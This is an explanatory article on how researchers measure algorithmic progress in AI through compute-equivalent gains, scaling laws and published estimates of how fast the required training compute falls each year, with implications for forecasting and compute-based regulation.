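# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: efficiency gains and newly possible capabilities

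## Training compute, scaling laws and what counts as better software

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods for building and training AI systems, as distinct from growth in computing hardware. Researchers usually measure it by how much computation training takes. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the computation, they count a tenfold gain. These estimates inform forecasts of AI development and policy on computing power, although the published yearly rates differ widely. The measure assumes that the old method would have reached the same performance with enough computation, and that assumption is in doubt for some recent advances.

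OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about the same amount of computation to train, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) infers from this pair that the computation needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by a factor of roughly two to five each year.

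The newer model also solves problems that were out of reach for GPT-3. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% on AIME 2025, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, with the help of software tools. Without tools, it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A much larger GPT-3 could plausibly have matched the newer model on MMLU, and the gain would then be the factor by which GPT-3's training computation would have had to grow. It is much less clear that a GPT-3 of any size could have solved competition mathematics at this level, and if none could, no such factor exists. Part of the difference also comes from the tools and from the computation gpt-oss-20b uses for each answer, which are not included in a count of training computation.

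### Compute, tokens and loss

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step on example text, which software first cuts into tokens (whole words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual designs the total comes to roughly six operations per parameter per token:

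C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, used a similar amount of compute. According to OpenAI's model card for the gpt-oss models, it has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, because each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. If pretraining took nearly all of the compute, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on about 15 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many as GPT-3. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as GPT-3.

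The first and traditionally the largest stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts the next token of a text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts its weights so as to make that token more probable. The average error over a text of T tokens is the pretraining loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The term p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the correct token xₜ after reading all the tokens before it, and the sum Σ runs over every token in the text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the loss on the last word is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about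 1.39. Perplexity is e to the power L, which is 4 in this example, meaning the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity. Researchers normally compute it on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss, when calculated with base-2 logarithms, is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text without error, if the reader has the same model. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one process.

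### Scaling laws and the irreducible floor

Loss falls in a regular way as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early evidence in 2020. Their plots, which the software podcast CoRecursive reprints, show test loss falling as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. A scaling law is a fitted curve of this sort. A simple version, for compute alone, is:

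L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss a given method reaches with training compute C. The constant A sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute.

Some invented but realistic numbers show how the curve behaves. Let E be 1.5 and α be 0.1, and suppose that at 10²² FLOP the avoidable part of the loss is 0.8, for a total of 2.3. Each thousandfold increase in compute then halves the avoidable part. At 10²⁵ FLOP the loss is about 1.9, and at 10²⁸ it is about 1.7. Steady improvement thus requires compute to multiply again and again, which is why a method that saves a constant factor is worth so much. Solving the same equation for compute gives the amount that a target loss requires:

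C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

As the target loss L falls towards E, the denominator approaches zero and the required compute grows without limit. In this example, no amount of compute can reach a target of 1.4.

The floor on loss has two parts. The first exists because some of any text is unpredictable in principle. No method can predict a stranger's digits after the words "my phone number is". The second comes from the method. A model that can use only the last ten tokens can't use a name from the previous page, whatever its size, so its floor is higher than that of a model that can use the whole document. Better software can remove only the second part. A new method that lowers only A reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of loss, one that raises α saves more as training runs grow, and one that lowers E makes some levels of loss attainable for the first time.

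E is hard to estimate because curves with different floors can be almost identical over the tested range and separate only far beyond it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties of using perplexity to set limits on AI development. A fitted floor is therefore weak evidence that a method has a hard limit, unless something in the method's design, like the ten-token window, also gives a reason to expect one.

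### From prediction to useful skills

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and developers reward the better ones, judged either by human preference or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of correctness. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks produces reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

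Loss on ordinary text does not capture most of this, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct answers, such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The two measures can give very different results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But developers can train towards benchmarks, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness.

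A reasoning model also needs more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses each time it answers, whereas training compute is used only once. The *International AI Safety Report* includes results for s1, a model whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science rose substantially as it received more compute per answer, with no further training. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ considerably in how much compute they use per answer.

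### Where progress comes from

Five changes can make a new AI system better than an old one, and they fall into different accounts.

| What changes | Example | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, or longer use of them | A bigger cluster, a run of several months | Training compute |
| Better chips | More operations per second or per dollar | Training compute |
| Better algorithms | A new network design or training method | Algorithmic progress and software progress |
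| Better data | Filtered web text, machine-written exercises | Software progress only |
| More computation per answer | A longer chain of thought | Inference compute |

In the last row, letting a model write at greater length counts as more inference compute, but the training that makes the extra length useful counts as better software.

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's analysis of training times, leaving the rest to more and better chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If both rates held, the largest training runs would take up an ever greater share of the world's chips, so the fivefold pace cannot last indefinitely.

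Researchers dispute how much software has contributed to AI progress, but two studies both attribute more of it to compute. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60–95% of the gains in pretraining to more compute and data and 5–40% to new algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute, compared with a 7.5-fold efficiency gain from algorithms that all developers share. It also finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. If these figures are right, the company that trains a model can affect its efficiency more than shared algorithmic progress does, and an average rate for the whole field hides much of the variation.

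### Algorithmic progress and software progress

In the strict sense, algorithmic progress means better network architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights) and training methods, with the data and hardware held fixed. The standard example is the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage with one another and replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Software progress is broader and also includes improvements in training data, such as removing duplicates and junk, finding a better mix of subjects, or training on text written by another model.

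Much of the literature uses "algorithmic progress" to cover better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, for example, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together and notes that people often call the resulting gains algorithmic progress. Ho also uses the term this way but thinks it is probably a misnomer, since better data may account for most of the gain. Researchers group the two because most estimates compare models that companies have released, and each such model combines new algorithms with new data. Their effects can't be separated using only a model's training compute, score and release date. Separating them requires training new models and changing one ingredient at a time.

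The phrase sometimes also covers reductions in the cost of running a finished model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares several well-known figures that seem to agree. One is Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction a year. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is a reduction of about threefold a year in the cost of running a finished model on a benchmark. Training a model with less compute and running one for less money are different achievements, so the match between the figures does not make either one more reliable.

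### Why the measurement matters

Forecasters often predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much compute it would need and when someone will be able to afford that much. Faster software progress makes the predicted date earlier. Ho cites a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative systems. The writer Scott Alexander later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because the model underestimated software progress.

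The rate of progress also affects how long a leading developer keeps its lead. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a capability level others had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At such rates, a small company or someone with harmful aims could soon do what only the largest companies could do before. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* suggests a longer lead, since if a good part of the efficiency gains is proprietary, they will spread more slowly than many people assume.

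Governments also use training compute in regulation. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as software improves, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop takes one year. Growth in inference compute weakens the threshold further, since it can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

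Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute if the important improvements pay off only in large training runs. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. To the extent that this holds, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that attempts to restrain algorithms while compute keeps growing would probably fail, because methods already in use would yield larger gains as compute grew.

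## Comparing methods by the compute they need for equal performance

Benchmark scores are poor units for comparing training methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five percentage points. Accuracy gains also don't convert directly into drops in pretraining loss. Comparing the training compute that methods need to reach equal performance avoids both problems.

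### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" for improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a finished model to use a calculator. The definition works for any change of method. Train a model with the new method and compute C, and measure its performance. Then find C′, the compute with which the old method would perform equally well. The gain is the ratio of the two:

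G = C′ / C, where P_old(C′) = P_new(C)

P_old(C) and P_new(C) are the best performances the old and new methods can reach with compute C. The comparison uses the best performance because a badly sized model wastes compute and makes the other method look more efficient. Hernandez and Brown found that merely shrinking one image-recognition network to suit an easier target made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching that target.

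Training the larger old-method model is usually too expensive, so researchers estimate C′ or a lower bound on it. Davidson and colleagues looked for published cases in which an improved model beat a bigger unimproved one. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on several mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. A twentyfold increase in compute would also improve the model at many other tasks, so tool use is not as valuable overall.

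A simple capability curve shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a model's capability score K depends on its training compute like this:

K = 10 × log₁₀(C) + b

Every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and b stands for the quality of the method. A new method raises b by 5. To match it, the old method needs compute C′ such that:

10 × log₁₀(C′) + b = 10 × log₁₀(C) + b + 5

The b on each side cancels, which leaves log₁₀(C′/C) = 0.5. The gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and it is the same for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP as for one of 10²⁶. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for capability scores estimated from 38 benchmarks. With natural logarithms and a slope of k, the gain is exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the improvement in b. The slope has a large effect on the result, since if a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same 5-point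 improvement would count as a tenfold gain.

### Effective compute

C′ is also the new model's effective compute, meaning the compute that a stated reference method would have needed to match it. It equals the actual training compute, C, times the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C. In the example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the old one. The figure means little without its reference method, because the same model has a higher effective compute relative to 2012 methods than to 2020 methods. OpenAI compares the idea to adjusting prices for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

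A 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues divides the gain further, between model size and data. It defines effective parameters and effective data, which grow as methods improve even if the actual numbers of parameters and tokens stay fixed. Training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If better methods doubled both quantities in a year, effective compute would quadruple.

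### AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, made the first influential measurement of this kind for neural networks. Their target was AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The copy they trained had the correct label among its five best guesses for about 79.1% of the test images.

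They then trained open-source versions of later networks, mostly with the recommended settings, and recorded when each one matched AlexNet. The compute up to that point is the number of operations per image, times the 1.28 million images in the training set, times the number of passes through the set. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four and used about half as many operations per image, so it needed 44 times less compute. The networks that held the record in between reached their savings in different ways:

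| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for instance, used more compute per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes over the training data. Over the period, the required compute halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same time.

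The trend is regular, but training details can shift it considerably. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had ended there, the total reduction would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more. Many newer networks first matched AlexNet at the 31st pass, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. At the rate of progress they measured, a fourfold gain takes more than two and a half years.

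Hernandez and Brown also estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the efficiency gain by the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. That compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency gain had reached 25-fold by 2018, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about a fifth of the increase.

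### Which benchmark, which metric, which threshold

Anyone who measures a gain this way has to decide what counts as equal performance, and that decision can change the result. Anson Ho's 2024 note *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* discusses the choices.

The measured rate of progress depends on the benchmark. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months instead of every 16. The rate also depends on the metric, even for one kind of model. Ho observes that the perplexity of language models fell fairly steadily, whereas their context length, the amount of text they can take in at once, grew slowly until around 2022. It then increased dramatically after the introduction of FlashAttention, a more efficient way to carry out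 the transformer's comparisons between tokens.

Which method comes out ahead can depend on the threshold, the level of performance that both methods have to reach. VGG-11, an image network that came after AlexNet, finished training at about 87% accuracy, compared with 79% for AlexNet. Yet it needed almost 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach 79%. VGG-11 is therefore less efficient at a threshold of 79% but clearly better at 85%, which AlexNet never reached.

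*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) measured how much the threshold matters on ImageNet. It used the share of images for which a network's top guess is correct, a stricter metric than Hernandez and Brown's.

| Accuracy threshold | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
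| 88% | 0.67 months |

The halving time varies more than tenfold, and the difference is much larger as a yearly rate. A halving time of 7.7 months means that the required compute falls about threefold a year, while one of 0.67 months would mean a fall of roughly 250,000-fold. An easy performance threshold makes algorithms look less important because old methods can reach it with a moderate increase in compute. If the threshold is hard, an old method might need an arbitrarily large increase, and algorithms then seem to account for almost all of the progress.

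Most of the variation, however, comes from the last row. The halving time shortens by less than a third between the 60% and 84% thresholds. The 88% threshold was at the edge of what was possible, just above the roughly 87% that a leading 2021 network achieved without additional training data. When Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, they also found little change, with a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. The ImageNet evidence therefore supports a fairly stable rate for levels of performance that several generations of networks have passed, but it gives no usable rate at the frontier.

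Results for language models are noisier. Ho, Denain and colleagues sorted models into narrow bands of capability and measured how fast the compute needed to reach each band fell. Their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year. Each band held only six to twelve models, and they consider the method quite unreliable. They also warn against comparing models released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a gain of 5¹², or over 200 million-fold, per year.

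Erdil and Besiroglu's remedy was to fit a scaling law to about a hundred published networks at once, so that they did not have to choose a threshold. In their model, accuracy depends on a data term and on a compute term of this form:

α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

The constant α₁ sets the starting level. Each year of progress adds α_year to the term, and each doubling of compute adds α_compute × ln 2. Progress is equivalent to doubling compute every (α_compute × ln 2) / α_year years. This is about eight months with the fitted values α_compute = 0.154 and α_year = 0.159. The average over many resampled versions of the data was nearly nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The model can also be used to estimate the sources of better performance, which are about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data according to Epoch AI's summary.

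The interval of 4 to 25 months includes the earlier figure of 16, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu say their central estimate is faster because AlexNet's performance is an easy threshold and because old networks rebuilt with modern software benefit from improvements the originals lacked.

Ho notes that fitting a curve requires a lot of good data, which is seldom available, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. The fit also uses the same α_compute for every year, so a year's progress is equivalent to the same increase in compute at every level of accuracy. If that were exactly true, the halving times in the table would all be equal. They differ between thresholds, and the fit averages over those differences without explaining them.

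### Two directions of comparison

The gain from the methods of 2020 to those of 2024 can be either the extra compute that the 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or the compute that the 2024 methods save when they only have to match 2020 performance. Ho finds that people often treat these as the same number, although they may differ. Davidson and colleagues define their gain as the extra compute, while Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is a saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the old method's performance, but defines the gain as a function f(C), which can vary with scale. A model trained with the new method and compute C/f(C) matches one trained with the old method and compute C.

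On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, both numbers are horizontal distances between the two methods' curves, measured at different heights. Suppose that the curves are straight lines with slopes k_old and k_new, in points per tenfold increase in compute, and that the new method leads by Δ points at compute C. The old method has to climb Δ points along its own line, while the new method can afford to slide down Δ points along its own:

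Extra compute for the old method = 10^(Δ / k_old)

Compute saved by the new method = 10^(Δ / k_new)

For any lead above zero, the two factors are equal only if the lines have the same slope. In the earlier example, both slopes were 10 and the lead was 5 points, so both factors were 3.2. If the new method instead gained 12.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, with the same 5-point lead at 10²² FLOP, the old method would still need 3.2 times as much compute to catch up, but the new method would save only a factor of 2.5. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the lead would be 10 points and the factors would be 10 and 6.3.

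This matters for the 7.5-million-fold estimate. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by asking how much more compute the models of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018. The factor of 25 in their calculation instead measures the reduction in compute needed to reach 2012 performance. One can replace the other only if the curves are parallel. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because their method misses the progress that made AlexNet's performance possible.

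Savings are easier to measure, since researchers only have to train small models up to an old standard. They are also the right measure for predicting when a smaller developer will be able to afford what a large one has already done. The extra compute an old method would need to match a new one is more relevant for judging how far new methods have moved the frontier, but researchers usually have to estimate it by extrapolating the old method's scaling law well beyond any run that anyone has done.

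### Strengths and assumptions

The main advantage of this measure is that it expresses gains on different benchmarks in the same unit. That unit also lets researchers compare progress in software with progress in hardware, as Hernandez and Brown did using Moore's law.

Gains also multiply across successive methods, so they add on a logarithmic scale. At a fixed level of performance, GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet-b0 needed about 10 times less than GoogLeNet, for a total factor of 44. This multiplication is exact for a chain of complete methods measured at one threshold, but it doesn't hold for components tested one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components individually from a small transformer and measured the loss in efficiency each time. Multiplying these factors and the gain from replacing the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold total gain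 over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They suggest that the components are suited to one another. Similarly, a Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would overestimate how much engines had improved.

A single figure for the gain is valid only if both methods can reach the target and their curves are parallel. Gundlach and colleagues leave their function undefined where the old method levels off below the target. If the curves aren't parallel, the figure applies only to the scale and direction of the original comparison.

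The count should also include all the compute that went into the result. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, which leaves out the automated search that helped to design EfficientNet. Similarly, the total for a model trained on a larger model's answers omits the compute used for the larger model. Improvements made after pretraining can also require much more compute each time the model is used. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and selected the best. This improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

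## Estimates of the yearly rate from published models

Researchers have estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites this range from the literature. The estimates are based on the training compute, release date and some measure of the capability of published models. Researchers either track how the least compute used to reach a fixed level of capability changes over time, or fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and date.

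### Tracking a fixed level of capability

A December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses the tracking method. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most compute figures from Epoch AI's database. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold on the index, such as 20 points.
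2. List the models that score at least that much, in order of release.
3. Keep each model that took less compute to train than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain.

If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the required compute falls by a factor of 10^s a year. At the 20-point threshold, s was 0.93 for eight models released between March 2023 and July 2025, so the required compute fell about 8.6-fold a year.

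Scher repeated the fit at thresholds five points apart. The median of the twelve slopes was 16-fold a year. A weighted mean, which leaves out the three highest thresholds because only two models define each line, was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Much of the gap between the median and the mean comes from the 45-point threshold, where the slope was about 30,000-fold a year. Without that threshold, the weighted mean would be about 25-fold. The line there starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, too large a drop to reflect a week of algorithmic progress. Removing both Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, lowered the mean only to 44-fold, so outliers don't explain the whole result. The median stayed at 16, which makes it the safer figure.

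Two of Alibaba's models provide a simple check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and performed better. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes so many more tokens per answer that it is more expensive to run, so the extra inference compute offsets part of the saving in training compute.

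The choice of level also affects the result for older models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried the tracking method in their 2024 study of language models. The compute needed to reach the level of Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. They based their main result on a statistical model instead.

### Fitting compute and date together

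That statistical model produced the best-known historical figure, a halving of the required compute about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took their data from around 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. They collected over 400 models, about 231 of which had all the necessary information. They measured capability by the loss on three standard collections of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. The main analysis includes at most three models from any paper, because models from the same paper tend to be alike and including more of them would make the result look more certain than it is.

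They started from the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which separates the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Better software enters the law by making each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

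N_eff = N × exp(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ a reference year, while α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

L = E + (A / N^α) × exp(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × exp(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α × α′ and β_year is β × β′. The fit finds values for the constants that best reproduce the published losses. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

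g = α_year / α + β_year / β

The required compute halves every ln 2 / g years. The fitted values were α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. Effective parameters therefore grew at a rate of about 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90, so g is 0.96 and the halving time is 8.7 months.

The median estimate of the halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their model by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate well from the data, but adding it back barely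 changed the halving time.

The estimate of total progress is much more reliable than the estimates of its parts. Neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero on its own, because a fit with a higher value for one tends to have a lower value for the other. The fits are therefore only weak evidence that nearly all of the progress came from using data better.

The trend implies that better software improved performance from 2014 to 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treat this figure with caution because no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They found no strong evidence that the pace changed over the period, but their method could have missed a modest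 change.

The study covers only pretraining. Parker Whitfill of MIT later found a bug in its code, but it made little difference to the numbers. According to Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the interval to 1.5- to 64-fold.

### Estimates from broader measures of capability

Later studies replaced loss with measures that also capture some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, uses the straight-line capability curve described earlier, in which the slope k is the value of more compute and b is the quality of the software. The study first estimates k within families of models that share a training recipe, so that differences in compute should account for differences in capability. It then calculates b for every model and measures how fast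 b rises among the most capable ones. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

The slope comes from only three model families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 gives a fourfold fall, while LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives a 20-fold fall. A lower slope means that less of the improvement is due to compute and more is due to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

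The estimate also depended on the method of analysis. Estimating one slope from all models with known compute lowered the rate to 2.7-fold a year. That slope is probably too steep, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software. Regressing capability on compute and release date together gave 20-fold a year, about seven times as high, from much the same data.

A third measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that time horizon depends on effective compute and solve for the contribution of software:

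growth of software = (growth of time horizon / γ) − growth of training compute

All growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage rise in time horizon that comes with a 1% rise in compute. The paper's estimate of γ is about 0.45. For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a rate of 1.19 a year, which would require effective compute to grow at a rate of 2.6 a year, or nearly 14-fold. If actual compute grew fourfold a year, software would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 3.4. The paper's estimate of the software factor is 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

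This approach has the advantage of using time horizon, which is closer to practical usefulness than loss is. But γ comes from just two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The Qwen time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the Llama ones come from a less careful application of METR's usual procedure.

| Source and method | Period | Stage of training | Yearly fall in required compute | Interval or range |
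|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, augmented scaling law | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon | 2019–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, slope from all models | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) |
| Same study, slope from three families | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across families |
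| Same study, tracking capability bands | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Same study, regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| MIRI, tracking thresholds | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 across thresholds |

Work from 2026 has largely reused these figures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year but uses threefold to calculate the growth of effective compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which examines whether AI research could become self-accelerating, also takes its rate from earlier work and notes that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

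### Why the estimates differ

Developers often keep training compute secret, so many of the most important models are missing from the data or have only rough compute estimates. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If it did, knowing its compute would make the drop that begins with Grok 3 look less steep.

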